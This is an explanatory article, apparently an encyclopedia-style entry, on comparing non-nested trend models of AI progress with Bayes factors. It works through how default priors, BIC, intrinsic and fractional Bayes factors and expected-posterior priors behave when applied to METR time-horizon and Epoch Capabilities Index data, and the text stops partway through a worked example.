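# Bayesian comparison of non-nested trend models of AI progress

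## Which trend models are compared, and what does a Bayesian comparison compute?

A trend model is a statistical model of how a quantity changes over time, made up of a curve with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an assumption about how far observations scatter around the curve. Forecasters fit trend models to records of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, then extend the curve to estimate when a given capability will arrive. Usually several curves fit the record about equally well, such as steady exponential growth, growth that speeds up, growth that levels off, and growth with a break in it. In a Bayesian model comparison, the forecaster gives each model a probability before looking at the data, then revises it according to how probable the data were under that model.

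The choice of curve can move a forecast by years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) forecast when AI systems would complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). The trend since 2019 pointed to mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 alone, based on only seven AI systems, put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

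At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, also could not tell whether a faster trend had replaced the long-run one. The best AI system could then do five-hour tasks about half the time, and the long-run trend implied that this time horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the trend might have become faster, she set her median guess at 24 hours. A month later, a newer AI system had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though she warned against taking the exact figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026).

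In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, METR reported that progress there on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Even if the figure is right, a single jump to a faster steady rate and the start of continuing acceleration look similar over one year of data. The blogger Zvi argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small differences in acceleration can become dramatic differences in when things happen.

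### The two data series

The time horizon is METR's measure. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each AI system, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = S(β(ln h − ln ℓ)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here ℓ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When ℓ equals h, the AI system has a 50% chance of success, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures human working time, not the AI system's. On 170 tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to ln h against release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also reports an 80% horizon. Kwa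 and colleagues had found that this horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at about the same pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some more open-ended ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a single score per AI system, estimated from many benchmarks together. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most become too easy within months or years, so no single one covers a long stretch of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them, with 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems, by assuming that

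score = S(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Only differences between C and D matter, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. On the scale of Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the AI system Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), so a straight line on the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth of the time horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives a rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period since late 2024, the horizon would double about every four months.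 An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The faster rate could be the start of an upward bend, or it could come from noise and differences between the two versions of the index.

A bend in the trend can also come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The pace of the trend seems more robust than its level. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons changed much more.

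### The candidate curves

In the table, y is the natural logarithm of the time horizon and t is time in years. The same formulas apply to the ECI, where y is the score itself.

| Trend model | Formula for y | Doubling time of the horizon | Becomes a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | a + bt | constant | always |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | shrinks, never reaching zero | at c = 0 |
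| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | shrinks at a pace set by p | at the excluded edge, p = 1 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | reaches zero at date t₀ | only in the limit, as t₀ recedes to infinity |
| Logistic with a ceiling | L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₁))) | shrinks until date t₁, then lengthens without end | only in the limit, as U − L grows to infinity |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) | changes once, at date τ | at d = 0 |

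In the straight-line model, the horizon grows by the same factor every year. Steady growth in computing power and steady improvement in methods would produce this, provided that neither runs into diminishing returns. The quadratic is the simplest model of superexponential growth, which is growth with a shrinking doubling time. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, and the horizon stays finite at every date. In the power law, the exponent p controls the amount of curvature and is estimated from the data.

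The hyperbolic curve has slope (y − a)²/b, so y grows faster as it rises, and y becomes infinite at the finite date t₀. This curve is a natural choice for someone who expects AI systems to speed up the research that produces better ones. The definition of the horizon allows an infinite value. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have one, since there might be no task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

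On the log scale, a logistic curve bends upward at first, runs nearly straight around its midpoint t₁, and then flattens towards its ceiling U. Kwa and colleagues name limits on the growth of computing power as a reason the trend could slow, and automation of AI research as a reason it could speed up. The evidence is mixed on how much automation contributed to the recent acceleration. Naam reports that METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Spending cannot keep accelerating indefinitely, so if their explanation is right, a later flattening would not be surprising.

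In the piecewise linear model, one event changes the rate of progress, which then stays constant. The obvious candidate is the 2024 arrival of reasoning AI systems, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Five of these six curves come from Epoch AI, which fitted eight curves to the ECI, the log time horizon and two other indices. Epoch AI's other three were separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI systems, a line with a logarithmic speed-up, and an exponential in y, which for the time horizon means doubly exponential growth. None of the eight has a ceiling, so the method can show whether growth has sped up, but not whether it is levelling off towards a limit.

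Past data may do little to distinguish the three curves, as an example with invented figures shows. Eighteen months ago, all three had a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of six months. The hyperbola has its singularity six years from today, and the logistic curve has its ceiling at 256 hours.

| Curve | Horizon three years ago | Horizon today | Time until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
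| Hyperbolic | 10.6 minutes | 13.5 hours | 1.0 years |
| Linear | 7.5 minutes | 8.0 hours | 2.2 years |
| Logistic | 8.2 minutes | 7.3 hours | 4.9 years |

Over three years of data, the curves always differ by less than a factor of two. For comparison, METR (2026) put the upper end of its interval for one AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.3 times the estimate. But the dates at which the three curves reach the month-long task span almost four years.

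### Nested and non-nested pairs

One trend model is nested in a second if fixing some of the second model's parameters turns it into the first. The straight line is nested in the quadratic (as the case c = 0) and in the piecewise line (as the case d = 0, where the slope does not change). A quadratic that rises from the start and bends upward is nested in the power law, as the case p = 2.

The hyperbola, by contrast, is not straight for any finite t₀. It approaches a line only as the singularity moves further into the future and b grows as the square of t₀, which keeps the slope over the observed years roughly constant. The logistic curve also approaches a line, when its floor and ceiling move apart without bound and k shrinks in inverse proportion to the gap. The line is therefore a limiting case of both curves but not a special case of either. Apart from flat lines, no parameter setting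 turns a logistic curve into a hyperbola or the reverse, because a logistic curve stays between its floor and ceiling while a hyperbola goes to infinity. Two models are called non-nested when, like these, neither is a special case of the other.

This matters because the likelihood-ratio test, the standard tool for comparing two fitted curves, assumes that the models are nested. The quadratic, for example, always fits at least as well as the line, because it becomes the line when c is zero. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If the line is true and the data are plentiful, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each parameter that the line holds fixed. A gain far out in the tail is evidence against the line.

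Neither the hyperbola nor the logistic curve is a special case of the other. Either one may fit better, and neither can be obtained by fixing parameters in the other, so the chi-square distribution does not apply to the difference in fit. Statisticians have devised versions of the likelihood-ratio test for non-nested models, but these rely on large-sample approximations, and AI trend datasets are small.

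The usual chi-square result can fail even when the models are nested. Under the restriction c ≥ 0, the straight line (c = 0) lies on the boundary of the quadratic's allowed range, but the theory requires it to lie inside. In the piecewise line, the date τ has no effect when d is zero, so the data carry no information about τ if the straight line is true. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, list as an advantage of the Bayesian approach that it does not require nested models, standard distributions or regular large-sample behaviour. They write that essentially all of classical model selection relies on at least one of the three.

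### From prior to posterior probability

A Bayesian comparison requires a likelihood and a prior for each trend model M. The likelihood, p(y | θ, M), is the probability (or probability density, for continuous measurements) of the whole observed series y if the curve is M and its parameters have values θ. It depends on the assumption about scatter, commonly that each observation equals the curve plus a normally distributed error. The prior, π(θ | M), is a probability distribution over the parameter values, fixed before looking at the data. For the hyperbola, it must include how probable each possible singularity date is.

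The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior:

m(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) π(θ | M) dθ.

A simulation can estimate the marginal likelihood of a model M by drawing thousands of parameter settings from the prior, computing the probability of the observed data under each, and taking the mean. This mean approximates the probability of the data under M and its prior, before any parameters are fitted. With three or four parameters and a few dozen data points, a computer does this quickly.

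The Bayes factor of one trend model against another is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. Berger and Pericchi describe it as the odds that the data provide for one against the other. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks exponential growth is three times as probable as hyperbolic growth, which gives hyperbolic growth a prior probability of 25%, and the data then yield a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of hyperbolic growth. The posterior odds are 6 × 1/3, or two to one, so the probability of hyperbolic growth rises to 67%. A colleague who began with even odds would get 86% from the same Bayes factor. Berger and Pericchi note that, for this reason, scientific reports often give the marginal likelihoods and let readers supply their own prior probabilities for the models.

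With more than two candidates the rule is

P(Mᵢ | y) = P(Mᵢ) m(y | Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) m(y | Mⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The posterior model probabilities add up to one over the list, so a curve that nobody put on the list gets nothing, however good it might have been.

Berger and Pericchi recommend keeping all the models where possible and weighting their predictions by their posterior probabilities, which is called Bayesian model averaging. If the three invented curves above had probabilities of 20% (hyperbolic), 50% (linear) and 30% (logistic), the chance of a month-long horizon within three years would be 70%, because the hyperbolic and linear curves reach it by then and the logistic curve does not. A real calculation would also average over the uncertain parameters within each curve.

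### Why flexibility costs something

When one model is nested in another, the more flexible one can always fit the data more closely, so comparing best fits would always favour it. Classical criteria correct for this by penalising each parameter, but Berger and Pericchi call the question of which penalty is best unanswerable. Counting parameters also cannot distinguish the quadratic from the hyperbola, since each has three. The marginal likelihood needs no added penalty because averaging the likelihood over the prior already penalises flexibility.

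Each trend model spreads a total probability of one over all the series that might have occurred. The straight-line model, with its prior, puts nearly all of it on series that look straight. The piecewise model must also cover series with kinks, early or late, upward or downward, so it has less left for straight ones. A straight record therefore has a higher probability under the straight-line model, even though the best-fitting piecewise line fits it at least as well. The piecewise model gives the higher probability to a record with a sharp kink.

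The break date alone shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prior spreads the break date τ evenly over six years, but the data fit well only if the break fell within one particular half-year. Eleven twelfths of the prior is then on dates that explain the data badly, so the average likelihood is about a twelfth of what it would be if the forecaster had named the right half-year in advance. A kink has to improve the fit by more than a factor of about twelve, and by more still because the change of slope is also uncertain, before the comparison favors the piecewise line over the straight one.

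Berger and Pericchi give a case simple enough to work out in full. There are n observations with normal errors of variance 1. Under M₁ their mean is zero. Under M₂ the mean is an unknown θ, with a normal prior centred on zero with variance K. One can think of θ as a departure from the trend that M₁ rules out. If z is the distance of the observed average from zero in standard errors, the Bayes factor for M₂ is

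B₂₁ = (nK + 1)^(−1/2) · exp[ (z²/2) · nK/(nK + 1) ].

The exponential reflects how much better M₂ can fit, and the factor in front is a penalty for not specifying θ in advance. With 15 observations and K = 1, the penalty divides the exponential by 4. At z = 2, which is just significant by a conventional test, the best-fitting θ makes the data 7.4 times as probable as under M₁, but the Bayes factor is only 1.6. At z = 3 it is 17, which clearly favours the more flexible model. At z = 0 it is one quarter, so the data favour the simpler model by four to one, whereas a significance test cannot provide positive support for the simpler model. The penalty also depends on K, and once K is large, widening the prior further lowers the Bayes factor for M₂ even though the data are unchanged.

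## Why do default priors distort the comparison?

Forecasters rarely have firm views about every parameter of every curve, so they often rely on default priors. A typical default is flat, with the same density at every value, or normal with a very large standard deviation. Such a prior has almost no effect on the estimates within a single trend model, but it can determine the result of a comparison between models.

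### The constant that does not cancel

Four invented observations show the difference. Let y be the logarithm of a time horizon relative to its known value at t = 0, so that every curve starts at zero. After 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, y is 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 4.1, and each observation has a normal error with standard deviation 1. Model 1, y = bt, describes steady exponential growth in the horizon. Model 2, y = ct², describes accelerating growth. The models are non-nested. By year six, their best fits give horizons that differ by a factor of about 74.

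A flat prior on the slope has the same density, π(b) = k, from minus infinity to infinity. The total area under it is infinite, which makes it an improper prior, and no value of k is more correct than any other. This does not matter for estimating b. If L(b) is the likelihood, Bayes' theorem gives

p(b | y) = k L(b) / ∫ k L(b) db,

and k cancels. The estimate is 1.03 per year with a standard deviation of 0.18, whatever k was.

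The marginal likelihood is the denominator alone, so there k remains. With a flat prior of height k₁ on b and one of height k₂ on c, the Bayes factor for model 1 is

B₁₂ = (k₁/k₂) · ∫ L₁(b) db / ∫ L₂(c) dc.

The data determine the ratio of the integrals but not k₁/k₂. Salmerón, Cano and Robert (2024) make the same point for improper priors generally in *On integral priors for multiple comparison in Bayesian model selection*. A forecaster could obtain any Bayes factor by choosing k₁ and k₂.

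Berger and Pericchi consider setting k₁ = k₂ reasonable when the parameters of the two models are essentially similar, as in a comparison of normal errors with heavier-tailed ones, where both models have a single scale parameter. They warn that it can be a bad idea when the models have different numbers of parameters. Many analysts also set the constants equal whenever the parameters have the same range, but Berger and Pericchi know of no formal justification for this. Here b and c have the same range, but b is a rate per year and c is a rate per year squared.

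### Why a very wide prior does not help

A normal prior with a huge standard deviation has a total probability of one, so it leaves no undefined constant. But the comparison now depends on the prior's width, as it would have depended on the constant. The normal-mean example from the previous section shows this. It has 15 observations with an average three standard errors from zero, and the prior on the departure θ has variance K.

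| Prior standard deviation of θ (√K) | Bayes factor for the model with a departure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 |

Once the prior is wide, each tenfold increase in its standard deviation divides the Bayes factor by ten. The same data favour a departure by 17 to one in the first row and count against it by 43 to one in the last. A prior with standard deviation 1,000 puts nearly all its probability on departures in the hundreds, which the data rule out. The penalty would be fair if the forecaster expected such departures, but usually the forecaster chose 1,000 only because it seemed large enough not to affect the result.

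Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox or Bartlett's paradox, after work by Harold Jeffreys from 1935 onwards and papers by Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett in 1957. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) states that widening the prior increasingly favours the smaller model regardless of the evidence. Berger and Pericchi advise never using arbitrary vague proper priors for model selection. They prefer even an improper prior, since it can give reasonable answers in simple problems. Statisticians have known about this sensitivity for decades, but *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* notes that practitioners still find it hard to judge how much to expect in their own analysis.

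### One data set in years, months and decades

For non-nested models, wide priors do not even favour a predictable side. Suppose b and c both have a normal prior with mean zero and the same very large standard deviation s. Write β for the parameter of either model and x for what it multiplies, which is t in model 1 and t² in model 2. The sum of squared errors then splits into two parts:

Σ(y − βx)² = R + S(β − β̂)²,

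where S = Σx², β̂ = Σxy/S is the best-fitting value, and R is the squared error that remains at the best fit.

The likelihood is (2π)^(−2) times the exponential of minus half this sum. As a function of β it is a narrow peak around β̂, and its integral over β contributes a factor √(2π/S). Across that peak the wide prior has an almost constant density of 1/(s√(2π)). Multiplying the pieces gives the marginal likelihood:

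m ≈ (2π)^(−2) · 1/(s√S) · e^(−R/2).

| Quantity | Model 1, y = bt | Model 2, y = ct² |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 | 1 + 16 + 81 + 256 = 354 |
| Σxy | 30.9 | 103.1 |
| Best-fitting value | 1.03 | 0.291 |
| R | 0.043 | 1.843 |

In the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, (2π)^(−2) and s cancel:

B₁₂ = √(354/30) · e^((1.843 − 0.043)/2) = 3.44 × 2.46 = 8.4.

Now measure time in months. Every t becomes 12 times larger, so S grows by a factor of 144 in model 1 and 20,736 in model 2. The curves fit exactly as well as before, so both values of R stay the same. The first factor becomes √(20,736 × 354 / (144 × 30)) = 41.2, and

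B₁₂ = 41.2 × 2.46 = 101.

When time is measured in decades, the Bayes factor for steady growth is 0.84. A forecaster who starts with even odds would give steady growth a probability of 99% when time is measured in months, 89% when it is in years and 46% when it is in decades.

Changing the units from years to months leaves the Bayes factor at 8.4 if the forecaster also converts the priors. A standard deviation of 100 per year for b becomes 8.3 per month, and one of 100 per year squared for c becomes 0.69 per month squared. Keeping the default of 100 distorts the comparison because it widens the two priors by different amounts. A standard deviation of 100 per month for b is 1,200 per year, while 100 per month squared for c is 14,400 per year squared. The prior on acceleration is now 12 times wider relative to the prior on the slope.

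This does not make 8.4 the right answer, because the year is an arbitrary unit. Only the factor of 2.46, which compares the two best fits, is independent of the units. The rest comes from the relative widths of two default priors, which the forecaster used to avoid judging how wide the priors should be.

### What "equally vague" would mean for AI trends

The candidate curves for AI progress have parameters in different units. A slope is a rate per year, a ceiling is a level of capability, and a singularity or a break has a date. A prior standard deviation of 100 would not express the same degree of ignorance about each of them.

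When a straight line is compared with a quadratic using equal flat priors on all parameters, changing the time unit from years to months multiplies the Bayes factor for the line by 144. The ECI's unit also affects the result, and it is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had chosen a unit one-tenth as large, every score difference would be ten times greater, and the same priors would give a Bayes factor ten times more favourable to the quadratic.

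Even with agreed units, a prior can be flat in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hyperbola's singularity lies between 1 and 100 years away but has no further opinion. A flat prior on the number of years gives a 9% chance that it comes within ten years. A flat prior on the logarithm of the number of years gives 50%, and a flat prior on the reciprocal gives 91%. All three could arguably be called uninformative, yet they would give quite different marginal likelihoods for data that favour an early date.

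Giving the same prior to parameters that share a name across models can also distort the comparison. Berger and Pericchi give the example of predicting a car's fuel consumption from its weight alone or from its weight and engine size. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so the coefficient on weight is larger in the first model, and an expert might centre its prior at 0.8 there and at 0.5 in the second. The meaning of b also changes between the trend models. In the straight line it is the growth rate throughout, but in the quadratic it is only the growth rate at t = 0, which for an accelerating series is lower than the average.

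Flat priors fail completely for some curves. As the hyperbola's singularity moves further into the future, the curve approaches a straight line, which fits most records fairly well. The likelihood therefore never drops to zero, however distant the singularity, and flat priors on all three parameters make the marginal likelihood infinite. The logistic curve has the same problem as its floor and ceiling move apart. More data do not fix this, so the forecaster has to use a proper prior for at least some of the parameters.

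### BIC

The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, appears to remove priors from the calculation. For a model with k parameters, n observations and maximum likelihood L̂,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L̂, and B₁₂ ≈ e^((BIC₂ − BIC₁)/2).

The formula comes from a large-sample approximation in which the marginal likelihood is roughly the height of the likelihood's peak, times its width, times the prior density at the peak. The width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter, which produces the term k ln n. BIC replaces everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the prior density, with a constant.

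In the four-point example, both models have one parameter, so the penalties cancel and BIC gives 2.46 whatever the units. Raftery (1995) recommended BIC to sociologists as simple, accurate and easy to use for comparing non-nested models.

BIC has an implicit prior, at least approximately. Berger and Pericchi report that Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman argued that BIC approximates the Bayes factor under a "unit information prior", a normal distribution that carries as much information as one typical observation. The argument applies to nested models, and the approximation is close when the simpler model is true and the sample is large. When those conditions don't hold, BIC is biased towards the more complex model.

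In the normal-mean example, the unit information prior is the one with K = 1, so the size of the bias can be computed. When the sample average is three standard errors from zero, 100 observations give a BIC-based Bayes factor of 9.0, compared with an exact value of 8.6. With four observations, BIC gives 45 and the exact value is 16. Kass and Wasserman argue that the bias matters little when the evidence is overwhelming. But Berger and Pericchi point out that moderate amounts of data, which are usually all that is available for AI trends, often give inconclusive evidence, and then the approximation cannot be trusted.

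BIC also needs a sample size, n, which is not obvious for AI data. For the ECI of Ho and colleagues, n could be the 179 AI systems or their 1,324 scores. Each extra parameter divides a model's marginal likelihood by about 13 in the first case and about 36 in the second. Neither count is clearly right, because scores from the same AI system are related, and so are AI systems from the same developer.

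Several of the candidate curves also violate the assumption of a single smooth peak that narrows as data accumulate. The violations come from the boundary at c = 0 and the break date τ, which also undermine the chi-square test. Berger and Pericchi place boundary cases outside BIC's ordinary scope. The likelihood is not smooth in τ because the fitted line bends abruptly at that date, so counting τ as one more ordinary parameter has no large-sample justification.

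### Training on part of the data

Intrinsic Bayes factors, which Berger and Pericchi introduced in 1996, use some of the real data to turn the improper priors into proper ones. The analyst sets aside a minimal training sample, the smallest set of observations that gives every model a proper posterior. That posterior then serves as the prior for the remaining data. Clare (2024), in *A Universal Robust Bound for the Intrinsic Bayes Factor*, sets out the proof that the arbitrary constants cancel. The result is

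B₁₂(trained) = B₁₂(all data) × B₂₁(training sample),

where both factors on the right use the improper priors. The ratio k₁/k₂ appears in the first and its inverse in the second.

In the four-point example, one observation is enough for training. With flat priors of height one, an observation at time t has marginal likelihood 1/t under model 1 and 1/t² under model 2, so the trained Bayes factor is 8.4/t. It is 8.4, 4.2, 2.8 or 2.1 when the training observation is the first, second, third or fourth, respectively. With time measured in months, the calculation is 101/(12t), which gives the same four values.

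The units no longer matter, but the result now depends on the training observation, which Clare describes as a new arbitrary element. The usual remedy is to average over all possible training samples. For model 1, the arithmetic mean of the Bayes factors is 4.4 and the median is 3.5. But if the analyst averages the Bayes factors for model 2 and then inverts the result, the Bayes factor for model 1 is 3.4 instead of 4.4. In *Objective Bayesian Methods for One-Sided Testing*, Moreno (2005) objects to this asymmetry because the posterior probabilities of the two models then don't add up to one. Berger and Pericchi recommend the median for non-nested models.

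Fractional Bayes factors, which Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1995, avoid the choice of training observations by using a fraction f of the whole likelihood:

B₁₂(fractional) = B₁₂(all data) × ∫ L₂(c)^f dc / ∫ L₁(b)^f db.

The integrals are again over flat priors. A common choice for f is the size of a minimal training sample divided by n, which here is 1/4. The terms that depend on the units cancel, leaving 2.46 raised to the power 1 − f, or 2.0. O'Hagan also suggested larger fractions to reduce sensitivity to the prior. One of these, √n/n, is 1/2 here and gives 1.6.

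| Method | Bayes factor for model 1, time in years | Time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, very wide normal priors | 8.4 | 101 |
| BIC | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic mean | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Intrinsic, median | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fractional, f = 1/4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

All the unit-free methods mildly favour steady growth, but their results differ by more than a factor of two. On other data they can favour different models. Berger and Pericchi compared normal errors with Cauchy errors, which have much heavier tails, on eight observations. The intrinsic Bayes factor favoured the Cauchy distribution by 1.88 to one, while the fractional Bayes factor, at 0.90, slightly favoured the normal. They consider the intrinsic result correct in that problem because the standard improper prior is already comparable across the models.

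Trend models with a break are difficult for both methods. A training sample that lies entirely before a possible break contains no information about the change of slope, so the prior on that change stays improper. If only two or three AI systems came after the break, using one of them for training leaves only one or two for the comparison. Berger and Pericchi make a similar point about a model for outliers when the data contain only one. Fractional Bayes factors use the same fraction of the information about every parameter, and Berger and Pericchi show that this can select the wrong model when there is far more data on some parameters than on others. Neither method works for the hyperbola with flat priors, because no training sample or fraction of the likelihood makes the integral finite.

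### When no actual prior lies behind the answer

Berger and Pericchi argue that a default method should at least approximate a Bayes factor from some reasonable prior, so that people can inspect the prior and read the result as odds. O'Hagan is less strict and defends borrowing information from the likelihood to make up for a weak prior. For nested models, intrinsic Bayes factors often meet Berger and Pericchi's standard. In the normal-mean example with K unspecified, the arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor behaves in large samples like a Bayes factor with a normal prior of variance 2.

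One problem in Berger and Mortera's *Default Bayes Factors for Non-Nested Hypothesis Testing* (1999), as Salmerón and colleagues describe it, is to decide whether the mean of a normal distribution is negative, zero or positive. The negative and positive hypotheses are non-nested because neither range contains the other. Berger and Mortera pointed out that the intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors in this problem do not correspond to genuine Bayes factors under any specific priors. A critic of the result therefore has no set of prior beliefs to examine and reject.

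Where a corresponding prior exists, it can favor one hypothesis. Berger and Pericchi report Berger and Mortera's calculations for a test of whether the mean of an exponential distribution lies below or above a fixed value. The prior corresponding to the fractional Bayes factor makes the lower range 2.67 times as probable as the upper one. For the median intrinsic Bayes factor, the ratio is 1.46. Moreno, however, says that no fractional or intrinsic prior exists for this test. The two accounts conflict on the fractional version, but the method is not neutral between the hypotheses under either account.

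Berger and Mortera's preferred solution was an encompassing model, a larger model that contains all the candidates. The analyst compares each candidate with the larger model and combines the results. Berger (2012) applied this approach in *Data-Driven Priors* to a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, with prior probabilities of one third each for no difference, a negative difference and a positive difference. The probability of no difference was 20% after 12 patients and 74% after 53.

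Moreno objects that the encompassing model receives a different prior in each comparison. In the exponential test with a dividing value of 1, its prior density for the mean θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1 + θ)) in the comparison with the lower range and to 1/(1 + θ) in the comparison with the upper range. The encompassing model's two marginal likelihoods therefore do not cancel, so the combined figure is not a Bayes factor for the two original models.

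In his own solution, he builds one proper prior around the single point where the two ranges meet and restricts it to each side, which gives both hypotheses a density proportional to 1/(1 + θ)². The hyperbola and the logistic curve have no such meeting point, apart from flat lines. Expected-posterior priors instead come from training every model on imaginary data from one shared distribution.

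## How do expected-posterior priors put the models on an equal footing?

Pérez and Berger (2002), in *Expected-posterior prior distributions for model selection*, called mismatched priors the most significant impediment to Bayesian model selection. Their expected-posterior priors use the same imaginary data for every model, leave no arbitrary constants in the Bayes factor, and do not depend on the units. However, the priors vary with the imaginary observations the forecaster chooses, and the method cannot supply a prior for every parameter of the AI trend curves.

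Berger describes an earlier use of imaginary data, proposed by Spiegelhalter and Smith in 1982. They took the smallest imaginary sample that gives both models a finite marginal likelihood and supports the simpler model as strongly as possible. They argued that the Bayes factor for such a small sample should be one, and set the arbitrary constants to make it so. The sample depends on which two models are compared, so the Bayes factors among three models can be inconsistent. They might favor model 1 over model 2 by two to one, and model 2 over model 3 by two to one, without favoring model 1 over model 3 by four to one.

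### From a baseline prior to a comparable one

Pérez and Berger's construction has four steps:

1. Give each model i a baseline prior πᵢ(θᵢ). It can be improper, for example flat.
2. Choose a common predictive distribution m*, and draw an imaginary training sample y* from it.
3. Compute each model's posterior given y*, as if y* were real data.
4. Average that posterior over all the samples that m* could produce.

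The average is the model's expected-posterior prior:

πᵢ*(θᵢ) = ∫ πᵢ(θᵢ | y*) m*(y*) dy*, where πᵢ(θᵢ | y*) = f(y* | θᵢ) πᵢ(θᵢ) / mᵢ(y*).

Here f is the likelihood and mᵢ(y*) is the marginal likelihood of the imaginary sample under the baseline prior. The forecaster then computes each model's marginal likelihood for the real data, using πᵢ* as the prior.

To see why the arbitrary constants disappear, multiply the baseline prior of model i by any number kᵢ. The posterior given y* becomes

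kᵢ f(y* | θᵢ) πᵢ(θᵢ) / ∫ kᵢ f(y* | θᵢ) πᵢ(θᵢ) dθᵢ,

and kᵢ cancels before the averaging begins. The distribution m* can be improper too, for instance if it comes from a model with a flat prior, and then it has its own arbitrary constant k. But the same m* appears in every model's prior, so k multiplies every marginal likelihood:

B₁₂ = k ∫ f(y | θ₁) π₁*(θ₁) dθ₁ / ( k ∫ f(y | θ₂) π₂*(θ₂) dθ₂ ).

With separate default priors, the Bayes factor contained the unknown ratio k₁/k₂. Now the ratio is k/k, which is one.

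If m* is proper, each expected-posterior prior is proper as well. Exchanging the order of integration gives

∫ πᵢ*(θᵢ) dθᵢ = ∫ m*(y*) [ ∫ πᵢ(θᵢ | y*) dθᵢ ] dy* = ∫ m*(y*) dy* = 1.

The inner integral equals one only if the imaginary sample gives a proper posterior, so m* must produce such samples with probability one. Berger and Pericchi (2004) warn in *Training Samples in Objective Bayesian Model Selection* that the prior can be highly unsatisfactory or even improper when this condition fails.

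Fouskakis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *Power-Expected-Posterior Priors as Mixtures of g-Priors in Normal Linear Models*, give an equivalent formula that makes the effect easier to picture:

πᵢ*(θᵢ) = πᵢ(θᵢ) × E[ m*(y*) / mᵢ(y*) ],

where the expectation is over imaginary data that model i generates with parameters θᵢ. Parameter values gain density if they tend to generate data that are more probable under m* than under the model's own baseline prior. A growth rate of 1,000 per year generates data that are almost impossible under any sensible m*, so it gets almost no weight, even if the baseline prior was flat.

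Each model gets a single prior, which the forecaster can plot and criticise. The Bayes factors are therefore consistent with one another across any number of models, as Pérez notes in his doctoral thesis, *Development of expected posterior prior distributions for model comparisons*.

### The four-point example solved

In the example from the previous section, y is 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 4.1 after 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Model 1 is y = bt and model 2 is y = ct². Both models reduce to noise alone when there is no growth (b = 0 or c = 0), so we can draw one imaginary observation y* at date t* from this shared case, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

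Given y*, a flat baseline prior on b leads to a normal posterior with mean y*/t* and variance 1/t*². Averaging over y* adds the variance of the mean, which is also 1/t*². The same steps for c, with t*² in place of t*, complete the pair:

b ~ N(0, 2/t*²) and c ~ N(0, 2/t*⁴).

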